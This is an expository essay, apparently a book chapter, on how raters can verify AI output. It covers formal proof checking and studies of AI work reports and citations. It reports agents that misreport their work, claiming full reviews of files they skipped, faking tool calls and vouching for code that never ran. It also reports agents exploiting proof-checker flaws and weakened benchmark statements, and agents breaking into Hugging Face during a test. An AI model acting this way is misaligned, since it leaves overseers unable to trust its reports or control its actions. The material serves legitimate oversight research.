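On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a solution that an internal version of its model Claude had found to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reported that the five-page argument had passed a machine check.

An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way. It may map some smaller flat part of the space into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the origin alone and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no.

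Few people can follow the construction, but anyone with a suitable computer can check the formal version. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal proof from the source files and traced the 55,855 definitions and theorems it depends on. The proof passed the official Lean kernel and two others, one written in Rust and one in Lean.

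The reader still has to decide whether the proof's assumptions are acceptable and confirm that the formal theorem answers the question mathematicians were asking, because no kernel can do either.

### What the proof assumes

Every formal proof starts from axioms, statements that the system accepts without proof. An added axiom can make a proof worthless. If a file declares as an axiom that 0 equals 1, that axiom can be used to prove anything, and the kernel will accept the proof because each step still follows the rules.

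Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the check marks beside a finished theorem appear even if an earlier result it depends on contains a "sorry". To catch this, a reader can run a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. Ordinary proofs use three standard axioms, and any other needs an explanation. The invariant subspace proof uses only those three. For the joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the command lists a fourth, which shows that the proof relies on compiled code. Claude had already written a real formal proof of the same theorem, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that it uses only the standard three.

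The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with "malicious" ones, meaning code that may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. Someone the reader trusts states the theorem in a separate file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem, uses only permitted axioms and passes several independently written proof-checking kernels. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends similarly strict checks whenever a model is rewarded in training for accepted proofs.

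Checking a proof with several kernels is safer than using one because a kernel can have bugs. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug that people had found with help from an OpenAI model. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more flaws that AI testing had found, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two proofs of a false statement. To pass every kernel, a false proof would have to exploit a flaw they all share, which is much less likely when different people wrote the kernels.

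### Whether the theorem is the claim

A correct proof can still prove the wrong statement. In the invariant subspace problem, a few words can change what has to be proved. The first two rows below draw on Google DeepMind's notes to its formal statement of the problem, and the other two on Go Check Yourself's audit.

| Change to the formal statement | Result |
|---|---|
| The space has finitely many dimensions (at least two) | Every operator has such a subspace, so no counterexample exists |
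| The space is non-separable, which makes it much larger | Every operator has such a subspace |
| The subspace doesn't have to be closed | Every operator has such a subspace |
| The space is a Banach space, which has lengths but not necessarily angles | Counterexamples have existed since the 1980s |

Any of the first three changes would make the theorem false, so a sound kernel would reject every attempted proof. The fourth is more dangerous because a valid proof could pass every kernel but establish only what mathematicians already knew. Go Check Yourself therefore expanded each definition in the theorem and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces.

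For some famous problems, the reader can rely on a statement that other people wrote. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic used comparator to confirm that Claude had proved that statement. *ProofVMM* (2026) lists a match with a trusted statement among the accepted criteria for a headline proof. Most claims a rater sees have no such statement, so the model may have to write the theorem as well as the proof.

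Models make mistakes when they translate mathematics into formal statements. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), 19% of one system's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics differed in meaning from the originals. The paper gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. If the formal version omits the condition that the set isn't empty, it is false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum.

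That mistake makes the theorem impossible to prove, so somebody will probably notice it, but a mistake in the other direction makes the theorem easier to prove. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some formal problems in a popular benchmark leave out part of the question or add an assumption that makes the proof easier, and a model that proves the easier version gets full credit. Rewarding accepted proofs filters out statements that are too strong to be true but keeps those that are too weak, so the remaining errors tend to favour the model.

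The bank's patch could also have come with a formal proof. The theorem might be that for every deposit, rate and number of quarters, the function returns the result of the compound-interest formula, rounded once to the nearest cent. The proof would cover every input, which no set of tests could do. The balance after two years would still be a cent short, because the theorem would contain the same misreading of the national standard as the code.

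### The explanation beside the proof

A model often supplies an explanation in ordinary language along with a formal proof, but the proof checker checks only the formal proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, so the check succeeded although the written argument was wrong.

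Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they say the written argument still needs ordinary peer review.

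The opposite mistake is to reject a formal proof because its intermediate steps look meaningless. In November 2026, L. Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 175,187 machine-written files without a paper. A critic named Nielsen objected that one of the proof's conditions, supposedly about geometry, was defined to be always true.

Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, built the files in 52 hours of computer time and confirmed that the empty condition was there. But the final theorem was Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and it used only the three standard axioms. A proof can include an empty condition and still be valid, just as it can include the fact that 2 equals 2. Schiller found no step that extracted information from the condition. The archive used Lean 4.33.1, which predates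 the fixes in 4.34.0, so the checks that others reported with independent kernels are especially valuable.

Nielsen's complaint would be fair if the files were meant to explain why the hypothesis is true. A mathematician who wants to reuse the method needs that explanation, and a rater who can't read Lean may have to rely on it alone. Such a rater, seeing a readable argument next to a successful machine check, can easily assume that the check verified the argument as well as the theorem, when it verified only the theorem.

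## Reports of work done, confidence and other assertions

A proof checker's result depends only on the formal proof, not on anything the model writes beside it. Much of an ordinary justification has no such check. For example, the model may write that it ran the tests, read every file or is 90% sure, and a rater who has only the text must decide how much to believe.

### What "all tests pass" is worth without a record

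Suppose the model that repaired the bank's function had left out the test and written only "all tests pass". That sentence is cheap talk. The developer learns very little from it, because the model could write it whether it had run the whole suite or nothing. The test itself could be hard evidence, because the developer could run it in two minutes.

A log of the session would help, provided software writes it and the model can't change it, but that condition can fail. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cite METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Those agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

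Even a true statement that tests passed can leave out which tests they were. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines failed work by coding agents, including 184 failures in which the agent's last test run had passed and the agent claimed success without hedging in its closing message. In 93 of them, the passing run was the project's own test suite. In the other 91, it was a script the agent had written or a run of selected tests. A rater who reads "tests pass" needs the log to tell these apart. The log sometimes also shows evidence of the failure. In at least 43 of 300 failures, a test that later failed in grading had already appeared in the agent's output and was still marked as failing the last time the agent mentioned it.

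Reading only the end of a log can be misleading. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) describes a helper script that could finish with "all tests clean" when no tests had run because npm, the program it needed to start them, was missing. A model that accurately repeated the script's last line would be passing on a false message.

### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents report work they didn't do. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. The files for each job were short enough for the models to take in all at once. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

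A file counted as "touched" if the agent, or a subagent working for it, had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous test for reading a file, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each final report with the list of untouched files. It labelled an incomplete run an "overclaim" if the agent claimed to have fully read a set of files but had left at least one untouched, an "omission" if the agent didn't mention the gap, and an "admission" if it did. Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions "misleading". They made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

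The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so they could see what the skipped reading cost.

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| It skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

These counts limit how much a rater can learn from the claim "I read every file". Even if the reports from all 366 complete runs included that claim, it was true in at most 366 of 775 cases, or 47%. That is higher than the 32% a rater would assume without reading the report, but far below the approval threshold of 75%.

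Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but anyone reading their reports would know to look further.

Making the agents more thorough did not make them more candid about work they left incomplete. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required the agents to use subagents. The agents then more often touched every file, but they didn't disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model.

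Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work. A grader who sees only the final report may give a lower rating to a report that admits a gap than to one that claims the work is complete. They didn't test this explanation. After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. This training evidently didn't solve the problem, though the rate might have been higher without it.

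The rates probably don't apply to everyday requests. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to require thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined most of them by testing them on Claude Opus. The study is good evidence about long, tedious reviews, which are also the jobs people most want to delegate.

### Reports from ordinary coding work

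Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. They first collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted it was false or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. Smaller numbers of claims misdescribed what a check had found, gave a faulty technical explanation, or credited work to the wrong file or version.

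The 69.3% is a share of claims already known to be bad, so it doesn't measure how often agents exaggerate. It may also be too high for bad claims in general, because users are more likely to notice a failed repair than a wrong count.

Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of a separate sample of 435 work reports. The error rates they give for an automatic detector, tested on 2,356 claims from these reports, imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. The conversations come from developers who agreed to publish their logs, so the rates in company projects could be higher or lower.

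Many of the false claims accompanied real work. In one case, the agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository, so the request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. In another, the agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. When the user tried the plugin, it hung. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have said it had tested the plugin only with a stand-in and hadn't checked startup in the real program.

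AgentSWE, the study in which coding agents built other AI agents, also compared the builders' final reports with the record of their work. Wang and colleagues had 61 reports from two of their three groups of tasks. They counted a report as unsupported only if the builder's own actions, files or feedback contradicted it, so a product's later failure on hidden tests wasn't enough by itself.

Forty reports asserted completion, and the record contradicted nine of them. The other 21 admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none. If admissions had been as unreliable as claims of completion, the chance of finding no contradictions among 21 would be

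$$(1 - 9/40)^{21} \approx 0.005$$

The real uncertainty is larger because the same five models wrote all the reports, but the direction of the result matches what the theory of soft information predicts. Admitting failure makes approval less likely, so training on approval does little to encourage false admissions.

In several of the unsupported reports, a model vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its bug-repair program produced the required output for both cases it could see, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A rater could detect that by comparing the delivered file with the logged ones, but not by reading the report.

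### Agents that did what they reported

Other experiments found far fewer problems. In Dhuri's test of coding agents on small programming tasks, the logs of Claude Code and Codex CLI were complete enough to show what each agent had run. In all 288 recorded steps, the agent ran the test suite before writing its final message, including the 11 steps, described earlier, in which Codex CLI reported success but failed most of the hidden tests.

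Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave coding agents small projects, each with a proper solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a hidden check. Parikh tested 14 combinations of a model and the software it runs in, with 12 attempts each. Most combinations never reported the job done after taking the shortcut, and the worst two did so twice. Parikh also compared the agents' final messages with the commands they had run, and counted messages that claimed that tests had passed when the agent had run none, concealed a destructive command, or said almost nothing about edited files. Gemini CLI had one of these problems in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most combinations had none.

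Seeing no shortcuts in 12 attempts is encouraging but doesn't rule out a substantial problem. An agent that took the shortcut 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of avoiding it in all 12.

Effort probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of Smyth and colleagues. Dhuri's applications had at most 124 lines of code, and running their tests takes one command. Reading every file in a large collection takes many steps, but a model can claim to have done it in one sentence. Smyth and colleagues similarly suggest that reports match the work done when tasks are easy, but not when they are hard or tedious. If that is right, a rater should find "I ran the tests" more believable than "I reviewed the whole codebase", even from the same model. No study here varied the effort while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is still a guess.

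The way researchers ask for a report also affects how many false claims they find. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had one model, GLM-5.2, play a text adventure and declare how its quest had ended. The game stopped when the model won, so any declaration that the quest was complete was false. In the first version, the model could declare the quest only complete or unreachable, and it made one of these strong claims in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder added "incomplete" as an option, these strong claims fell to 7 of 40 games. In another comparison, adding one sentence that explained what counted as winning reduced false verdicts from 18 of 59 games to none of 58.

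Bronder tested a single model in an artificial world, and the player may have chosen "incomplete" partly because nobody could mark it wrong. Still, a form that offers only "done" or "failed" seems likely to produce false reports of both kinds. The agents in Parikh's study and in Smyth and colleagues' study wrote free text, so they could always admit a gap.

### Stated confidence

A statement such as "I am 90% sure" isn't a claim about work, and no log can confirm it. It can be compared only with results over many answers. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says "95%" scores

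$$0.6 \times (1-0.95)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-0.95)^2 \approx 0.36$$

If a model that was right 60% of the time always said "60%", it would score 0.24. Its confidence would be well calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the model was right, but useless to a rater deciding which answers to approve, because every answer would come with the same number.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used this score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that answers at random with suitably low confidence. Two models scored better than the human tester. Scores generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models didn't always score better. A rater therefore can't assume that a strong model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

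Confidence helps a rater pick out correct answers only if it is higher for those answers than for wrong ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested this on unsolved mathematics in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and gave odds for each. The researchers removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. When a conjecture it settled was randomly paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher odds about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

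A signal of that strength could be just enough for the rater in the running example, where 60% of answers are correct. Suppose the model says "confident" for 71% of its correct answers and 29% of its wrong ones. A confident answer is then correct with probability

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.71}{0.6 \times 0.71 + 0.4 \times 0.29} \approx 0.79$$

The rater would approve the confident answers and gain about 8 points per hundred. But if training then rewarded the model for winning approval, it would label wrong answers "confident" too, and the advantage would disappear. Khaitan and colleagues asked the model for odds in a study where it gained nothing by exaggerating.

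A model's internal activity may contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could read a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from models' internal activity. The pattern behind the stated confidence was almost unrelated to the pattern behind this estimate, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction. When the researchers adjusted the models' activity so that the stated confidence followed the internal estimate, the stated confidence became better calibrated. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which a developer may have but a rater who reads the answer does not.

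### The model's account of its own reasoning

Models also describe how they arrived at an answer. The one that repaired the bank's function might write, "I noticed that the documentation calls the rate nominal, so I divided by the number of periods." This sentence both argues for the patch and describes how the model reached it. The developer can check the argument by reading the documentation and the code. Reading them does not show whether the documentation influenced the model, which may have recognised a common bug and looked for a supporting line afterwards.

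Smyth and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) on written reasoning that leaves out what drove the answer. Bronder cites experiments by Lindsey (2025), who altered models' internal activity and asked the models to report on it. Their reports were sometimes accurate, but not reliably.

Someone who can rerun a model can test part of its account of how it used documentation to write a patch. If the model writes the same patch without the documentation, the documentation probably wasn't necessary. A rater who has only one finished reply can't run this test. That often doesn't matter for judging the patch, because a sound argument supports it however the model found it. How the model found the patch matters more when the rater wants to know whether it will get the next one right.

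Accounts of causes outside the model deserve the same caution. Yang and colleagues describe an agent repairing a silent audio application. A subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The final report presented this as the established cause, although nothing the agent had observed singled out that component.

### Whether a justification helps a rater find errors

A rater sees all of these parts together, and a weak assertion may do no harm if the rest of the justification exposes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues devised a score for the justification as a whole, called balanced verifiability. A rater first judges answers without justifications, and the researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether the rater judged it correctly. For each group, they calculate how often a rater who sees the justification reaches the right verdict.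 The score is the unweighted average of these four rates.

In this invented example, 90 of 100 answers are correct. The last two columns give the number of right verdicts with each of two styles of justification.

| Group | Answers | Persuasive style | Checkable style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, accepted without justification | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Correct answer, rejected without justification | 10 | 10 | 7 |
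| Wrong answer, rejected without justification | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong answer, accepted without justification | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The persuasive style gives the rater 91 right verdicts and the checkable style 90, so ordinary accuracy slightly favours persuasion. The balanced scores are

$$\frac{1.00 + 1.00 + 0.25 + 0}{4} \approx 0.56 \qquad \frac{0.95 + 0.70 + 1.00 + 0.50}{4} \approx 0.79$$

A rater who accepted everything would get 0.5. The earlier rater, who loses 3 points for each approved error, scores 63 points with the persuasive style, 74 with the checkable style and 62 with no justification. The balanced score also has a weakness, because the six answers in the last row count as much as the 80 in the first.

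Zhu and colleagues' human study found little evidence that justifications help capable readers. The students' accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger experiments used AI raters, which agreed only moderately with the students, so small differences in those results may not hold for people.

Better models did not produce more helpful justifications. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest balanced scores, mainly because raters did worse at judging these models' wrong answers. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler. The score partly accounts for this by separating errors that raters catch unaided from those they don't. Within two families of small models, training greatly raised accuracy but hardly changed the balanced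 score. On grade-school maths, the score peaked before preference training and then fell.

Rewriting the justifications didn't reliably help either. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, a more professional style and simpler language. On grade-school maths, all three lowered the score for every model they tested. They also reworded the answers each model was least confident in to sound uncertain. If the models' confidence had been a good guide, rewording only some of the answers would have worked best. In most settings, rewording all or none of them worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02. The models may have had better information internally, but the study's three measures of confidence didn't capture it.

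Two methods did help, and both added information that the original justification lacked. For maths, a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed, which raised the balanced score by 0.024 to 0.083. This method didn't work consistently for factual questions. For those, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each factual claim, and the rewritten justification marked the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086.

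These results largely agree with Fok and Weld's (2023) argument in *In Search of Verifiability*. Researchers had long hoped that explanations would let a person and an AI system make better decisions together than either could alone, but experiments had mostly failed to show this. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets the person verify the system's answer. Clearer wording doesn't help someone who still can't check the facts.

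The fact-checking method fits the argument less well. A rater who sees "incorrect" beside a claim is relying on Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than verifying the claim. The label is another assertion, and it helps because the checker has more factual knowledge than the small models that wrote the justifications. If the checker were no better than the original model, the gain would probably be much smaller. This kind of verification by proxy depends on knowing that the checker is reliable.

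Fok and Weld also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation is given. That seems right for advice on whether to take a job, but too pessimistic for much of programming. The model that repaired the bank's function could have given the search it ran and listed the places where other code calls the function, instead of writing that it had reviewed the whole codebase. The developer could then repeat the search in under a minute and read the code at each place, without having to trust the model's account of its review.

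## How often people check evidence and what they reward

The bank's developer could repeat the model's search in under a minute, but might not bother. Evidence that a rater could check works as hard evidence only if somebody checks it, or if the sender expects a check and leaves out whatever would fail it.

Take the earlier rater, who approves an answer that is at least 75% likely to be correct, in the case where 60% of answers are. Suppose every answer comes with a citation, and the citation supports the claim for 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the rater reads the source and finds support, the answer is correct with probability

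$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.82$$

and the rater approves it. A rater who never opens the source sees a citation beside every answer, learns nothing from it and stays at 0.60. For that rater even the genuine citations are cheap talk.

Suppose other raters have checked citations so often that training has taught the model to leave out ones that would fail a check. An answer with a citation is then correct 82% of the time, and a rater can rely on the citation without opening it. So each rater benefits from other raters' checks and has less reason to check citations themselves.

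People also have a good reason not to check when they rightly trust a system, because checking gains them very little. In the example, checking raises the rater's score from zero to $54 - 3 \times 12 = 18$ points per hundred answers. If 95% of answers were correct, the same checks would add about 1 point.

### How often people look

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ten questions of their own, read a short ChatGPT answer to each and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. The citations were either "valid" (the top Google results for the text of the answer) or random (results from other participants' questions).

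Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, and they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Ding and colleagues counted a participant as checking a citation when they held the mouse over its bracketed numeral, which showed the web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.77%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did it at least once. This is weak evidence of checking, since an address shows only roughly what a page is about and some of the mouse movements may have been accidental. Participants probably read the source for an even smaller share of answers.

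Valid and random citations looked the same until a participant held the mouse over a numeral. Any real difference in trust between the two must therefore have come from the minority who did this. Finding one irrelevant address may also have affected how they rated later answers.

Two later studies recorded clicks as well.

| Study | People | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
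| Ding and colleagues | 197 online participants who saw citations | Holding the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 US adults using Google | Going straight from the results page to a cited source | About 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students using nine chatbots | Holding the mouse over a reference, or clicking it | At most about 22% and 12% |

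The lowest figure comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which uses a month of ordinary browsing records from March 2025. It covers only the first three sources in each AI summary and only the page that a person visited next. Many searches also have nothing at stake, so the figure doesn't show that people skip 99% of the checks that matter. Still, people weren't reading other sources instead, since they clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% on pages without one.

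The twelve students in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) had more reason to check references, because they were asked to judge whether the answers were accurate. They still mostly judged accuracy without opening any references. They checked most often when using ChatGPT. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. The sample is too small for a precise estimate of how often people check.

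Averages like these probably hide large differences between topics. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) had people choose which of two sentences more needed a citation, and medical statements ranked above every other category. People may also open more sources on medical questions, though those who want a citation won't necessarily read it. None of these studies covers code, and a developer who needs a program to work has a stronger reason to run it than a web user has to open a source.

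### Why checking went with lower trust

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they had checked. Participants chose what to check, and people who already doubt an answer are more likely to look at its sources, so the result doesn't show that checking causes distrust. Ding and colleagues predicted the result because they expected doubt to lead to checking, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is partly to stop monitoring them.

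Checking may also have lowered trust when the cited address had nothing to do with the question. Participants who checked a random citation rated the answer 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the benefit of a citation seems to have disappeared for people who looked at a bad one. But these people may have been more doubtful to begin with. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers would have to randomly assign which answers people check, for instance by opening the source for them.

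If doubt prompts people to check, the average checking rate overstates how often they check persuasive wrong answers. Suppose a quarter of answers look doubtful, and people check 30% of those but only 3% of the rest. The average is then about 10%, close to the rate in the experiment, yet people don't check 97% of the wrong answers that read well. Training on approval favours answers that read well, so it would tend to shift a model's errors towards answers that people rarely check.

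### What Search Arena's users preferred

Votes between answers are closer to the data developers train on than trust ratings are. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 such votes on a public website. A visitor asks a question, two anonymous models with web search reply side by side, and the visitor can vote for one, call a tie or reject both. The visitor can also click the citations in each reply.

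Miroyan and colleagues analysed the votes with the same formula that reward models use, but let each answer's score depend on features such as its length and number of citations. Answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209), as did longer answers (0.334).

To test whether the quality of the citations mattered, the researchers took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split the answers into claims and paired each claim with the page cited for it. Software downloaded the pages, and the model labelled each pair by whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. People checked some of the labels. The researchers then counted the pairs with each label in every answer and added the counts to the analysis.

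Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. In either case, an answer with a one-unit advantage on the researchers' scale would beat an otherwise equal answer about 57% of the time. Citing pages that contradicted the answer had no significant effect on how people voted.

These are correlations, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may have won for some other reason, such as covering more material. The "irrelevant" label is also broad, including pages on a neighbouring topic and claims that go slightly beyond the cited page, mismatches that a reader could miss even after clicking. But a reward model would learn the correlation whatever its cause. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automatic judge can come to rely on a feature even if it doesn't cause people's preferences.

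Suppose a reward model learned exactly these coefficients, and half of a model's answers had one extra unit of citations before training. By the formula for ideal training, at $\beta = 5$ the share of answers with the extra citations would rise to 81% if the citations support their claims and 79% if they are irrelevant. The reward for an irrelevant citation is 93% of the reward for a supporting one. Irrelevant citations are also easier to produce, since they can link to any page, so training on these votes would reward adding links far more than finding the right source.

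Rewarding the number of citations wouldn't reliably favour accurate models either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries (2026)* asked chatbots about the news and told them to cite their sources. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of responses, but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources second most often, in 97.8% of responses, and ranked fifth in accuracy, at 85.0%.

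### What researchers preferred

Votes by researchers on scientific questions look different. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar website for questions about scientific literature. In the first phase, they recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and trained them for an hour. In each comparison, two models receive the same 30 passages from papers, and each writes an answer that cites them.

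| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Members of the public | Mainly researchers |
| Questions | Anything | Scientific literature |
| Where citations come from | Each model's own web search | The same set of papers for both models |
| Could voters open the sources? | Yes | Yes |
| Coefficient for number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Coefficient for supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
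| Coefficient for irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

The most important row is the last, which shows that SciArena's voters tended to reject answers whose citations didn't support their claims. If a reward model learned the SciArena coefficients, the same training as before would raise the share of answers with extra supporting citations from 50% to 68% and cut the share with extra citations that don't support the claims to 32%. The two websites' coefficients aren't in strictly comparable units, but the difference in sign doesn't depend on the units.

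Hou and colleagues examined 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons in more detail. They controlled for the length of the answers, how much each said that the other didn't, and differences between models, subjects and kinds of question. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. An answer whose sources were one standard deviation more diverse was 1.8 points more likely to win, though that estimate is barely statistically significant. The age of the cited papers made no clear difference.

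The preference for fewer citations is easy to misread. Hou and colleagues measured diversity with a formula from information theory,

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and so does one that cites the same four papers twice each. An answer that cites eight papers once each scores 3. With diversity held fixed, then, a higher count mostly means citing the same papers again. The researchers apparently disliked repetition, which is different from disliking a long list of sources.

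The second dataset that Hou and colleagues used, ResearchQA, is much smaller, with 169 usable comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training. The effects were in the same direction but larger, at 11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for the number of citations. Its answers use numbered citations with a reference list at the end, and sometimes a citation is missing from the list or a listed reference is never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points.

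A mismatch is visible on the page, so even a rater with 72 seconds can catch it. Penalizing it is sensible because it can be a sign of an invented reference. But a model can avoid the penalty by tidying the list, without making sure that any of the papers supports its claims.

### Which explanations the data can separate

The number of citations had a positive effect in Search Arena and a negative one in Hou and colleagues' analysis, partly because the effect was calculated differently. Zhao and colleagues, who ran SciArena, got a small positive coefficient from votes that overlap with the ones Hou and colleagues used. They didn't separate source diversity from the number of citations, so a new source and a repeated one both counted as one more citation. The Search Arena figure has the same limitation. The difference in sign alone therefore doesn't show that the public likes citations and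 experts don't.

Voters in the two studies also treated irrelevant citations differently, but how the researchers counted citations is a much weaker explanation for this contrast. Both teams had a language model label the citations and put the totals into the same kind of formula. SciArena's team combined irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so a strong reaction to contradictions could account for some of its negative coefficient. In Search Arena, though, even contradictions had no clear effect.

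Access to the sources doesn't explain much by itself, because voters on both websites could open them. It matters whether they did, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues report how often the researchers opened a paper. Researchers may not have needed to open papers they already knew. Someone who works on batteries may know what a famous battery paper found and can spot a false account of it from memory, but would still have to check papers they don't know.

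That leaves expertise and the task, which the data can't separate. The researchers were working within their own fields, on questions that depend on the literature. Search Arena's visitors asked about anything from laptops to television characters, and may have cared more about a useful answer than about its sources. ResearchQA can't separate the two either, because it also pairs experts with scientific questions, but it does show that the preference for diverse sources without repetition isn't limited to one website.

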